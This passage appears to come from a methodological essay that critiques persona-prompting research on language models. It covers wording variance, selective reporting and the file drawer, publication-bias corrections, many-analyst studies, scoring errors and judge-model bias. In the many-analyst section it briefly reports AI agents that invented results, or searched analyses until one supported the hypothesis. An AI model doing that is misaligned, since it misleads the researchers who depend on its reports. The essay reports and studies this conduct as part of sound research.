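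Suppose that accuracy varies across equivalent wordings of a persona with a standard deviation of one percentage point, roughly what the figures for GPT-4 and MMLU suggest, and that the persona switches 20% of answers between right and wrong. The table gives the standard error of the persona effect in percentage points. The last column shows how often the usual 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for variation among questions, would contain the true average effect if the study used one wording.

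| Questions | One wording | Five wordings | 30 wordings | Usual interval is right (one wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0% |

With 250 questions, testing more wordings of a persona prompt hardly reduces the error, because most of it comes from the choice of questions. The choice of wording causes more error than the choice of questions when there are 10,000 questions. Adding questions narrows the usual confidence interval around the effect of the one wording tested, so the interval contains the average effect across wordings less often.

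Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. In simulations with a single AI judge and a single prompt, the 95% intervals were about right for samples of 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Both the judge and the prompt's wording contributed to that error.

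Kong and colleagues had only 254 questions on AQuA, so testing more wordings alone would have done little to make their estimate more precise. Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles in four templates, so one unlucky wording can't explain why they found no general gain. However, all their prompts were short, and longer personas might behave differently.

### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells Clark's thought experiment. Two experimenters each pick a different set of nouns and verbs at random and compare how people perform with the nouns and with the verbs. If each checks only whether the result would hold for other people, both can report a significant difference that disappears with another set of words.

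Testing more people does not show whether a result depends on the wording, just as asking more questions does not show this in a study with one persona sentence. The corridor experiment used a single set of words about old age. If the slowdown had been real, it might have come from the stereotype of old people or from a few of the words, and testing another thousand students with the same words could not have shown which. Null results have the same limit. The professor study had 4,493 students, but everyone in the professor group followed the same instruction, so the study's narrow confidence interval applies only to that instruction. The nine earlier experiments by Shanks and colleagues were much smaller, but they used several variants of the procedure, which adds evidence that the choice of instruction did not cause the null result.

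The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which treats both the participants and the words as samples from larger populations. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recounts how psychologists adopted these models and uses them to re-examine a well-known test of mathematical reasoning. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that most prompting studies still make a version of the same mistake by treating one answer from a language model as typical of everything it might have written.

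Persona sentences can be treated as a sample from a larger population even though nobody draws them at random. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that this is justified for the words in psychology experiments if the researcher could have chosen other words and wants the conclusion to hold for them too.

A developer who has already settled on one sentence doesn't need to generalize to other wordings. If the application will always send exactly "You are a helpful coding assistant", only the performance of that sentence matters, and the variance between wordings can be left out of the calculation. But the result then applies to one sentence in one model. Sclar and colleagues found that the performance of prompt formats correlated only weakly between models, so the developer would have to repeat the test after switching models.

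## Selective reporting within and between studies

A researcher who tries several wordings of a persona has to choose which scores to report. If the choice depends on the scores, the published effect will be too large on average, even if every number in the paper is correct. The same bias arises across studies when researchers publish only the experiments that worked.

### The best of six prompts

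The 2026 study by Khan and colleagues shows how selection works inside a single paper. The team tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, for 140 model-benchmark pairs. Their role prompt told the model to use its knowledge as an expert, such as a mathematician or a literacy specialist, and to think step by step. They placed this prompt before the question, after it, or in two parts around it. The two baselines were the bare question and the question followed by "Let's think step by step".

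The number of role prompts varied by model. The team asked each of the 15 open-weight models 100 times which of eight roles suited the benchmark, and kept the two most frequent answers. Placing each of these two roles in three positions gave six prompts, which the paper's appendix confirms apart from a few irregular cells. The team tested three smaller OpenAI models with all eight roles, or 24 prompts. It mostly tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only the role that had scored highest with GPT-4o mini.

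The main tables report only the highest score that any role prompt achieved for each pair. Khan and colleagues disclose this and list the other scores in the appendix. But they chose the winning prompt using the same questions on which they report its score, so any luck that helped it win also inflates its lead over the baselines.

The paper says that the method beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of pairs. Its tables show 85 wins out of 140, or 61%. (In a second version of the method, each model named its own role. Counting the better of the two versions raises the total to 87.)

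If all the prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, each would be equally likely to come top. With six role prompts and two baselines, a role prompt would win in six cases out of eight, or 75%. With 24 role prompts and two baselines, one would win in 24 cases out of 26, or 92%. The real figures are lower, at 59 wins in 105 pairs (56%) for the open-weight models and 17 in 21 (81%) for the three smaller OpenAI models.

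The 75% figure assumes that the chance errors of the eight prompts are no more alike within one group than between groups. But the role prompts share most of their words, so their scores probably rise and fall together to some extent. If the scores of the six role prompts always rose and fell together, the six would count as a single prompt and win one time in three. For equally good prompts, the expected win rate is therefore between 33% and 75%, and the observed 56% is within that range. The win rate is no evidence that roles help, and it doesn't show that they do harm.

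Khan and colleagues rely on the "broad empirical consensus" across 20 models and seven datasets instead of paired significance tests. Making many comparisons reduces chance error because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't reduce selection bias, which pushes every comparison in the same direction. A paired test such as McNemar's wouldn't remove this bias either, because it assumes the prompt was chosen in advance.

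### Which gains are too large for luck

The size of the gains is more informative than the number of wins. If scores follow a bell curve, the best score from six equally good prompts will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above their true accuracy, and the best score from two will be 0.56 above it. Luck alone therefore gives the best of the six role prompts an average lead of about 0.7 standard deviations.

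If switching between any two prompts changes whether the answer is right on 30% of questions, roughly the highest share that Kim and colleagues found with a persona, each prompt's score on AQuA varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the average lead from luck is 1.7 points. The next table gives this average lead for each benchmark, along with the lead that luck would exceed in only about one in 1,000 pairs. The last two columns show how many of the 15 open-weight models had a gain above that threshold and how many had an equally unlikely loss.

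| Benchmark | Questions | Average lead from luck (points) | Lead exceeded once in 1,000 (points) | Models with a larger gain | Models with an equally unlikely loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 254 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 500 | 1.2 | 6.8 | 2 | 9 |
| TriviaQA (reading) | 1,000 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 1 | 1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |
| RACE-m (reading) | 1,436 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 2 | 3 |
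| StrategyQA (common sense) | 2,290 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2 | 5 |
| RACE-h (reading) | 3,498 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 5 | 7 |

Thirteen of the 105 gains are too large to attribute to chance, which would produce about 0.1 gains of that size on average. But 25 losses are also too large, even though selecting the best of six prompts makes losses less likely. The thresholds are approximate, and accounting for the similarity of the role prompts would reduce the number of losses that pass. Even so, the prompts clearly raised some scores and lowered others.

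A model's score can change without any change in its ability. One model, Gemma 3 (12B), accounts for four of the 13 gains, including the paper's largest, 44 points on AQuA. Its baseline score on AQuA was 23%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, although it solved 86% of the algebra problems in another benchmark. The program that extracts the answers probably misread the model's baseline replies.

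According to the paper's introduction, the method achieves "12–44% higher accuracy" than the baselines. Only five of the 140 pairs gained 12 points or more over the stronger baseline, even if we count the better of the method's two versions. The version with listed roles had a median gain of 0.4 points.

### What the unselected prompts show

Khan and colleagues published all their scores, so anyone can calculate the result without the selection. The table shows this result for AQuA and the three models that received 24 role prompts.

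| Model | Stronger baseline (%) | Best role prompt (%) | Average role prompt (%) | Role prompts above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.3 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 20 of 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 3 of 24 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76.0 | 78.0 | 66.9 | 1 of 24 |

The main results present role prompting as a success for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, the average role prompt beat the baseline by about four points, less than half the reported gain of nine. For the other two, the average role prompt did worse than the baseline. GPT-4.1 nano's reported gain of two points comes from the only one of 24 prompts that beat the baseline. That prompt told the model it was an expert physician and put the role before the algebra question. When the physician role came after the question, accuracy was 52.4%.

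On AQuA, GPT-4o mini scored highest as a literacy specialist, although Khan and colleagues conclude that roles suited to the task do best, such as the mathematician for arithmetic. As a mathematician, the model scored between 62.6% and 68.5%, below the baseline in all three positions.

Selection also distorts the follow-up experiments. The team took the highest-scoring prompt for each of six models on three benchmarks and removed the word "expert". Accuracy fell in 15 of 18 cases, and they concluded that explicit mentions of expertise matter. But a prompt chosen for a score that was partly luck will usually outscore any altered version, which wasn't selected the same way. Some decline would be likely even if the word had no effect.

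Comparing two altered versions avoids this problem, since the team had not selected either by its score. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" gave a worse result than deleting "expert" in 17 of the 18 cases. This is better evidence that the models react to the stated level of skill, but it shows that "amateur" does harm and leaves open whether "expert" helps.

The paper recommends optimising the position of the role for each model and task. This is reasonable if a developer chooses the position using one set of questions and measures the gain on another. A developer who uses the same questions for both will find a gain almost every time.

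### Choosing a persona in hindsight

Zheng and colleagues found no single role that helped in general, then tested whether a program could choose a good role for each question. They used one model from each of their four model families. To keep choosing roles separate from testing them, they split the 2,410 questions into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test.

Their simplest strategies were to pick a role at random, to use the role with the best score on the training questions, and to use the best-scoring role from the question's field. Another was to choose the role whose prompt was most similar in meaning to the question. They also trained two classifiers, one to identify the question's field, so that the program could use the best role from that field, and one to predict directly which of the 162 roles would succeed.

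For comparison, they used the test answers to pick the best role for each question and calculated the resulting accuracy. This score was significantly higher than the score without a persona, and none of the real strategies came close to it. Most did only slightly better than a random role, and with Qwen2.5 (72B) they did worse than random.

Choosing the best role in hindsight produces this pattern even if no role is better than any other. Suppose that a model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and 25% incorrectly. On the remaining 15%, its answer depends on small accidents of wording and is right half of the time. Every role then scores about 67.5%. But for each uncertain question, at least one of the 162 roles will almost certainly have given the right answer, so a person who picks the best role for each question afterwards scores about 75%. The extra 7.5 points can't be gained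 in practice, because nobody can predict from the role and the question which roles will answer an uncertain question correctly.

If each role had only a 1% chance of producing the right answer to a question, at least one of 162 roles would still succeed 80% of the time. Choosing the best role for each question therefore gives a high upper limit on accuracy for almost any model that sometimes changes its answers.

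The results fit this explanation. The strategy failed even though the field classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Knowing a question's field didn't reveal which role would succeed. The classifier that predicted roles seemed accurate for the two strongest models, scoring 0.71 for Llama 3 (70B) and 0.77 for Qwen2.5 (72B), where 1 is perfect. That is probably because these models answer many questions correctly with almost any role, so a classifier can do well by predicting success nearly everywhere.

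Zheng and colleagues suggest that a persona's effect on a particular question may be inherently unpredictable. Their experiment doesn't prove this, since a better classifier trained on more than about 1,700 questions might find a pattern. To help settle this, researchers could run a control in which they pick, for each question, the best of 162 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" or the best of 162 random answers to the same prompt. If picking in hindsight raised accuracy as much as it did with personas, the gain would have nothing to do with roles. None of the strategies Zheng and colleagues tested included such a control.

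### The file drawer

Readers can correct for selection within a paper if it reports every score. When a whole experiment goes unpublished, they don't know that anything is missing. Psychologists call this the file-drawer problem. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that not publishing failures used to be rational, because finding a record of a failed experiment took more effort than repeating it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on automated research systems, cites evidence from 2010 that the share of positive results was rising across scientific disciplines.

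Selective reporting is an especially serious problem for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. In the dispute over priming, Bargh argued in 2012 that meta-analysis was the proper way to answer questions about replicability. Kahneman warned in a letter that year that many people suspected a file drawer of unpublished results large enough to undermine meta-analysis.

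The table shows how large the distortion can be when a prime has no effect and researchers publish only statistically significant results in the predicted direction. It covers three study sizes and gives effects in Cohen's d.

| Participants per group | Standard error of d | Smallest significant d | Average published d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 120 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 480 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

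With equal numbers of each size, the published studies have a simple average effect of 0.35, although the true effect is zero. A field would need to run 40 studies for every one it published to get this result through non-publication alone. It would need far fewer if researchers could also try several outcomes or exclusion rules within each study and report only the one that shows an effect.

### How the correction methods work

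The published record in this example contains clues to what is missing, and each correction method uses a different one.

A funnel plot shows each study as a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so without selection the points form a symmetrical funnel around the true effect. In the example, the left side of the funnel is empty, and the points lie further to the right as the studies get smaller.

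Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the symmetry. It removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side, estimates the centre of what remains, then puts the removed studies back and adds their mirror images on the empty side. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest effects. But researchers are more likely to drop studies because the results were not significant, and trim-and-fill then usually corrects too little.

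Regression methods fit a line through the same points:

observed effect = a + b × standard error

The slope b measures how strongly the effects grow as studies get less precise. The intercept a is the predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero. In the example, the average published effect is always 2.34 times the standard error, so the intercept is zero, which is the true effect.

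The line is less reliable with real data. If most studies are small, the intercept is an extrapolation far beyond them. Small studies may also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, because a laboratory that expects a strong effect needs fewer participants, or a small study can use a more intensive procedure. The regression would then remove a real effect along with the bias.

P-curve analysis sets aside the missing studies and uses only the significant p-values. If there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them are below 0.01. If there is a real effect and studies have 80% power, about 74% are below 0.01. A curve with many very small p-values therefore indicates that at least some of the studies detected something real, though not necessarily all, because a few strong effects can produce this curve even when the other findings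 are false positives. The result also depends on which p-value the analyst takes from a paper that reports several.

Selection models estimate or assume how much more likely a significant result is to be published, and adjust the average effect to match. A related sensitivity analysis calculates how strong the preference for positive results would have to be to explain the whole effect. Both methods assume that published non-significant studies are representative of unpublished ones.

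### What the priming meta-analyses found

Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, collected 352 effects of priming people with words connected to an action or goal. The average d was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. Using corrections that included trim-and-fill and p-curve, they judged publication bias to be minimal. The psychologist Daniël Lakens objected that "all publication bias alarm bells go off" in the data and that the methods were out of date.

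Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, used newer methods and more data, 862 effects from 351 studies. They included primes such as money or religion that don't name a behaviour. The average d was 0.37, and it remained stable under a selection model and a sensitivity analysis. (The two teams share a senior author, Dolores Albarracín, so their conclusions are not fully independent.)

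A 2019 meta-analysis of money priming by Lodder and colleagues found an average d of 0.31 across 246 effects. The effect was significant in both published and unpublished studies, but not in preregistered ones.

The file drawer alone can't easily explain the money-priming result. If researchers had only withheld their failures, unpublished studies should show little or no effect. But researchers can also choose among outcomes and exclusions after seeing the data in studies they don't publish, and preregistration removes much of that freedom. They may also be more willing to send a meta-analyst their successes. The pattern therefore suggests selection within studies as well as between them, though preregistered studies may also have tested different versions of the prime.

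Estimates of the money priming effect vary so much that their average means little. Lodder and colleagues estimated that 81% of the variation was due to something other than chance. Their figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.34, which is as large as the average. About 95% of the true effects would then lie between −0.36 and 0.98. Methods of correcting for selective reporting work poorly when effects differ this much.

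These averages differ sharply from the replication results. In the survey by Mac Giolla and colleagues, close replications had an average d of 0.14, and the independent ones among them averaged 0.002. Part of the difference may come from which studies each team included. Dai and colleagues required a neutral control group, which excludes comparisons between two primes, such as the 23-laboratory test of professors against hooligans.

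The correction methods Dai and colleagues used could also have missed the bias. A selection model can adjust for unpublished studies, but it uses the published effects as reported. If researchers inflated those effects by choosing among several analyses, the corrected average will still be too high. The results of the independent replications fit this explanation well.

Different corrections for publication bias give contradictory results for religious priming. Dai and colleagues list a 2016 meta-analysis with an average d of 0.40, which stayed significant after trim-and-fill and p-curve. When van Elk and colleagues reanalysed the data, a regression correction indicated that the whole effect was due to publication bias, while a Bayesian correction still indicated a real effect. They concluded that meta-analysis could not settle the question and called for a large preregistered replication.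 That seems right for behavioural priming in general, since each method gives the correct answer only if its assumption about the missing studies holds, and nobody can check that assumption without seeing those studies.

### Registered reports

Registered reports offer a more direct way to measure selection. Reviewers assess the question and the method before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

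Some of that gap may reflect the choice of topics, since researchers often used registered reports to replicate findings they had reason to doubt. But a rate of 96% is implausible even without the comparison, because it would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and nearly every study to have enough participants. If the true effect of priming were 0.35, as the meta-analyses suggest, an original study of average size (63 participants) would reach significance only about 28% of the time.

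### Publication bias in persona research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no meta-analysis of persona prompting and no estimate of how many persona experiments go unpublished. The closest to a survey is Luz de Araujo and colleagues' review of 21 papers. In October 2024 they searched the main archive of language-processing papers for "persona" and "role-play" and got 170 results. Nine of these used personas explicitly to improve performance, and they found the other 12 among papers that cited those nine.

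The review describes which personas, tasks and models the papers used, but it doesn't count how many reported gains. Even that count would be weak evidence about publication bias, because the search looked for papers that used personas to improve performance, and such papers are likely to report favourable results. The results are also less independent than the number of papers suggests, because 15 of the 21 tested only OpenAI models, and an oddity of one ChatGPT version could affect many of them.

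Luz de Araujo and colleagues name three papers that lacked a no-persona control. One is a 2023 study by Salewski and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues cite as showing that telling a model to act as an expert raises accuracy. The study compared personas only with each other, so a meta-analysis could not combine any gain it found with gains over a no-persona baseline.

Null results do now reach the public. The 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues appeared at a leading conference, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes tests of six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, in which expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. These reports came after personas had become standard advice, which made a null result newsworthy. In early 2023, a researcher who found that "You are a mathematician"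 changed nothing had less reason to write a paper about it.

The file drawer of unreported results could be larger for persona prompting than for psychology because persona experiments take less work. A priming study takes weeks of work with students, so abandoning one is a loss. Anyone can test a persona on a few hundred questions in an afternoon, and many developers presumably do so without keeping a record. With so many informal trials, even a small share of lucky results would be enough to fill a prompting guide.

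The methods psychologists use to detect selective reporting would be difficult to apply to persona studies. A funnel plot needs a standard error for each effect, and most persona papers don't report one. Their effects also come from very different tasks. Of the twelve tests Kong and colleagues used, AQuA had the fewest questions and a gain of 10.3 points, while StrategyQA had the most and gained one point. Selective reporting can produce this pattern of larger gains on smaller tests, but algebra and common-sense questions could easily respond differently to a role.

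*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of more than 2,000 reports on systems that send each request to a suitable model or component, faced a similar problem because it counted the direction of each result instead of its size, which ruled out funnel plots. The review instead compared how often preprints and papers with a named journal or conference reported an improvement, adjusting for scale and year. Persona researchers could do the same, but this would only reveal selection by journals and conferences and would miss experiments that never became preprints.

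When papers report comparable effects, it is possible to formally correct for selective reporting. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) studied how design decisions affect language model performance, and checked whether less precise estimates tended to be larger. After correction, three popular architectural features had small effects on accuracy, between about 1.5 and 3.4 points, with only about six estimates for each. The paper notes that the correction cannot account for designs that nobody trained or reported.

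A meta-analysis of persona prompting could start from better data than meta-analyses of priming did. Khan and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues have released their code and data or results. With every model's answer to every question, an analyst could calculate the paired standard errors that the papers omit, and average over all the prompts a team tried instead of using only the best-performing one.

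## How scoring and analysis choices change the result

Analysts of a persona study have to decide how to score the model's replies and how to estimate the persona's effect from those scores. Two analysts can make different, reasonable decisions and get different effects from the same replies. Researchers in psychology and other fields have measured how large such differences can be through many-analyst studies, in which many independent teams use the same data to answer the same question.

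### Football referees and brain scans

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees. They asked each team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for a player with very light skin. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

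The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that darker-skinned players received significantly more red cards, and nine found no significant difference. The teams disagreed less than the full range suggests, because 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and the highest was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. But some estimates with narrow intervals also conflicted. One team's interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05 and another's from 1.70 to 1.72. A confidence interval accounts for chance error within one analysis, but not for the analyst's choice of analysis.

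The teams used 21 combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or height. The type of statistical model also seemed to matter: 11 of the 15 teams with logistic models found a significant effect, compared with three of the six with linear models. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of the analyses did not explain the spread in results. One team leader noticed that some teams might have missed significance because they controlled for a player's club and league. This was questionable because the data gave each player's current club, while the red cards came from his whole career.

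Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar test with brain scans in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (2020). Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses, and no two processed the scans the same way. For five hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported an effect. Whether a team reported an effect was related to how much it smoothed the images, which software it used and how it corrected for testing many parts of the brain at once. Many teams reached different conclusions even though their maps of brain activity were similar partway through the analysis.

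### Did the teams answer the same question?

Critics of the football study say its question was too vague. Some teams compared dark-skinned and light-skinned players directly, while others tried to isolate discrimination by holding everything else equal. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, or deliberately tried unusual methods. If teams answer different questions, their disagreement is weak evidence about whether analysis is reliable.

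A later reanalysis supports this objection. It kept to the question about discrimination and ran 486 versions of the analysis with different reasonable controls. The odds ratios had a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The original teams' standard deviation was 0.45, or about 0.18 without two extreme teams. Asking a precise question therefore removed most of the spread in the estimates, but not the disagreement about significance. The effect was significant in 68% of the versions and 69% of the original teams' analyses.

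*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) partly answers the objection. The researchers had AI agents analyse the football data, data from a trial of AI tools for programmers, and American election surveys. Each agent had to estimate a quantity defined in advance. Another AI model then rejected invalid analyses, such as those that invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed, but these still disagreed, and on the election surveys they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

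The reply answers the critics only in part, because the auditor was a language model and what counts as a valid analysis depends on the standards it applied. One of the paper's own tests also fits the critics' view. When the agents received the documented method of one of the teams in the original football study, their estimates clustered around that team's result.

### AI agents as analysts

Bertran and colleagues also gave their agents personas, so their experiment is an unusual kind of persona study. The prompt described the hypothesis neutrally, as plausible or as implausible, or told the agent to look for supporting evidence. The most extreme version encouraged the agent to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between this persona and the most sceptical one, depending on the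 dataset. The audit reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The large effect came from an explicit instruction to search for a result. It shows how easily a researcher who asks an AI agent to analyse a persona study could get the answer they hope for, but it does not show that an identity alone changes how a model analyses data.

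In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for one American investment fund and six hypotheses about the market. A single choice often explained most of the disagreement, though on other hypotheses no single choice dominated. On trading volume, 95% of the variance between agents came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 points of annual growth, but among agents that made the same choice, it spanned at most 0.25.

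The AI agents disagreed almost as much after receiving written reviews from other agents as they had before. They disagreed much less after seeing the five highest-rated reports, but mostly because they imitated those reports. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right method. The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had, so reasonable analyses can probably differ by more than theirs did.

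### The choices in a persona study

Persona studies involve fewer decisions than an analysis of football careers, but several of them can change the result.

| Decision | Common options |
|---|---|
| How to extract the answer | First matching letter or number; a phrase such as "The answer is"; a judge model |
| How to treat a refusal | Count it as wrong; leave it out; report it separately |
| Which baseline to use | No added text; "You are a helpful assistant"; "Let's think step by step" |
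| Who judges open-ended answers | People; a model from the same developer; a model from another developer |
| How to average | Each question counts equally; each test counts equally; the median test |
| Which significance test to use | Paired; unpaired; a regression across models and tasks |

In Kong and colleagues' twelve tests of ChatGPT, the size of the persona effect depends heavily on the choice of average. The mean effect was 12.7 points if each test counts equally and 9.3 if each question does, while the median was 2.6. Three puzzles with very large gains raised both means, so the median is closer to what a user could expect on a typical test from the set.

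The choice of significance test matters most for borderline results. Kim and colleagues' result on StrategyQA has a p-value of 0.05 in a paired test. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.15, assuming an accuracy between 50% and 70%.

### Better reasoning or a more readable answer?

To score a multiple-choice test automatically, a program has to find the chosen letter in a reply that may be several paragraphs long. Khan and colleagues write that their program selects the first item that fits the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E. A program that followed this rule literally could mistake the first word of "A train travels 60 miles" for option A. Khan and colleagues also mention searching for phrases such as "The answer is" and scanning the reply in reverse, but they don't make clear how the program combines these rules. In arithmetic, the first number in a worked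 solution is usually copied from the question, so the program must have done more than select the first number to produce the high scores they report.

The issue matters for their largest reported gain, which came from Gemma 3 (12B), a small open-weight model from Google. The model scored 20.87% on AQuA's five-option algebra questions, about what guessing would achieve, but 67.32% with the role of a software developer placed after the question. Selecting the best of several prompts can't explain this gain, because even the worst of the six role prompts scored 48.43%.

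| Test | Guessing (%) | Question only (%) | "Step by step" (%) | Best role prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 20 | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| RACE-h (reading) | 25 | 23.7 | 57.6 | 71.3 |
| RACE-m (easier reading) | 25 | 43.5 | 75.4 | 88.4 |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 25 | 85.4 | 32.8 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic, no options) | about 0 | 86.2 | 85.2 | 87.4 |

One explanation is that the role made the model reason better. The paper includes this model's answers to a question about rounding numbers down. Without a role, the model chose B, or A when asked to think step by step. With a role, it chose D, which is correct. On that question at least, the role prompt came with a better answer, not just a more readable one.

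The other explanation is that the role changed how the model formatted its answer, so the program could read it more often. In the same example, both replies without a role put the letter inside a typesetting command that draws a box, while the reply to the main role prompt gave the letter in bold with the text of the option. If the program often picked up a stray letter instead of the model's choice, the score would be close to chance even if most answers were right.

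On OpenBookQA, adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score from 85.4% to 32.8%. Khan and colleagues suspect that this kind of prompt works badly on common-sense questions, but a loss of more than 50 points seems too large for that alone to explain. Scoring errors may also have contributed, because a longer reply contains more letters that a program could mistake for the answer.

In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, extracting the model's answers from its replies was probably a problem. When Gemma 2 (9B) played a poet, it scored 3.9% on AQuA, or ten questions out of 254, while random guessing would get about 51 right. Lack of ability does not normally push a score that far below chance, but replying in verse without naming an option would. Khan and colleagues instead interpret the low scores of poets and comedians as a sign that models struggle with irrelevant expertise.

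They also tested competition mathematics with a prescribed answer format. Compared with the better of the two baselines, Gemma 3's best role prompt gained less than a point on three topics, lost between 1.8 and 7.4 points on three others, and gained 11 points on intermediate algebra. This suggests that the role adds little when the format is fixed. But the questions differed from AQuA's, so the large gain on AQuA could still be partly real.

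A direct check would be to have people read the model's replies to all 254 questions, with and without the role, and record the option each reply chooses, without knowing which prompt produced it. If the baseline's accuracy rose from 21% to about 65%, the gain would have come from the scoring, and if it stayed near 21%, the role would have improved the answers. Both could also contribute. If, for example, the readers found 57% for the baseline and 70% for the role, the true gain would be 13 points, and the other 33 or so would have come from the scoring. Until someone does this, we won't know what caused the 46-point difference.

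### How much prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that the same problem has made models look much more sensitive to wording than they are. It tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark and scored the answers in two ways. The conventional methods used fixed rules or, on multiple-choice tests, compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The other method gave a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and had it decide whether the reply matched the correct answer.

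On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 (9B) scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On harder science questions, the correlation for the same models rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

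The comparison does not isolate the effect of misreading answers, because on the multiple-choice tests the two methods also scored different things. Conventional scoring used the probabilities of the options, while the judge assessed a written reply, and some models may do better when they can write. On competition mathematics, the conventional program could recognise that two differently written formulas were equivalent, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. The stability therefore came from recognising correct answers in different forms, which a carefully written program can also do.

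To check the judge model, people marked 600 answers on each of the six benchmarks, and their verdicts closely matched the model's. But on 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 prompt templates still led to a right answer and at least one to a wrong answer.

No direct reply to the paper appears to have been published by early December 2026. Its argument is relevant to personas because a role often changes the style of a reply, perhaps more than paraphrasing the question does. Rigid scoring can then make a persona seem to help or hurt. Rigid scoring doesn't explain every effect of wording, however, since Messing still found a small one on MMLU.

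### Bias in judge models

The choice of judge model can affect the result even when the judge has the correct answer and its task is fairly simple. *Flaw or Artifact?* repeated its test on school science questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of Gemini. Every model's average accuracy was within a point of its average under Gemini. But for answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o mini. A researcher using Gemini as the judge would therefore have found that model four times as sensitive to wording. Gemini marked its own answers slightly lower than GPT-4o mini did, so it did not favour them.

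Judging the quality of an open-ended answer is harder, because there is no answer key. Judges may favour longer answers, the answer they read first, or text in a style like their own. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* reduced the effect of reading order by randomising the order of the answers. But the detailed role prompts led to longer answers with more caveats and technical terms. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated these answers higher for expertise, by up to 0.29 points on a five-point scale. Some of that gain could be due to the judge favouring longer answers.

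Length can't have raised every score, since the same judge rated the longer answers as less clear. To separate expertise from length, researchers could compare answers of similar length, or add harmless filler to the baseline's answers and see whether the expertise score rises. Length may also have raised scores in the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, which likewise relied on a model to judge quality.

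When two prompts score almost the same, the weights used to combine several ratings into one score can determine which prompt wins. The judge gave each answer six ratings, and their plain mean was 4.33 both for the baseline, which had no role, and for a prompt with a detailed role that a model had picked to suit the question. Counting expertise double puts the role prompt ahead by 0.04, while counting clarity double puts the baseline ahead by 0.05. The published overall averages, 4.390 for the baseline and 4.382 for the role prompt, are not the plain means of the six ratings, so they must come from some other weighting or selection.

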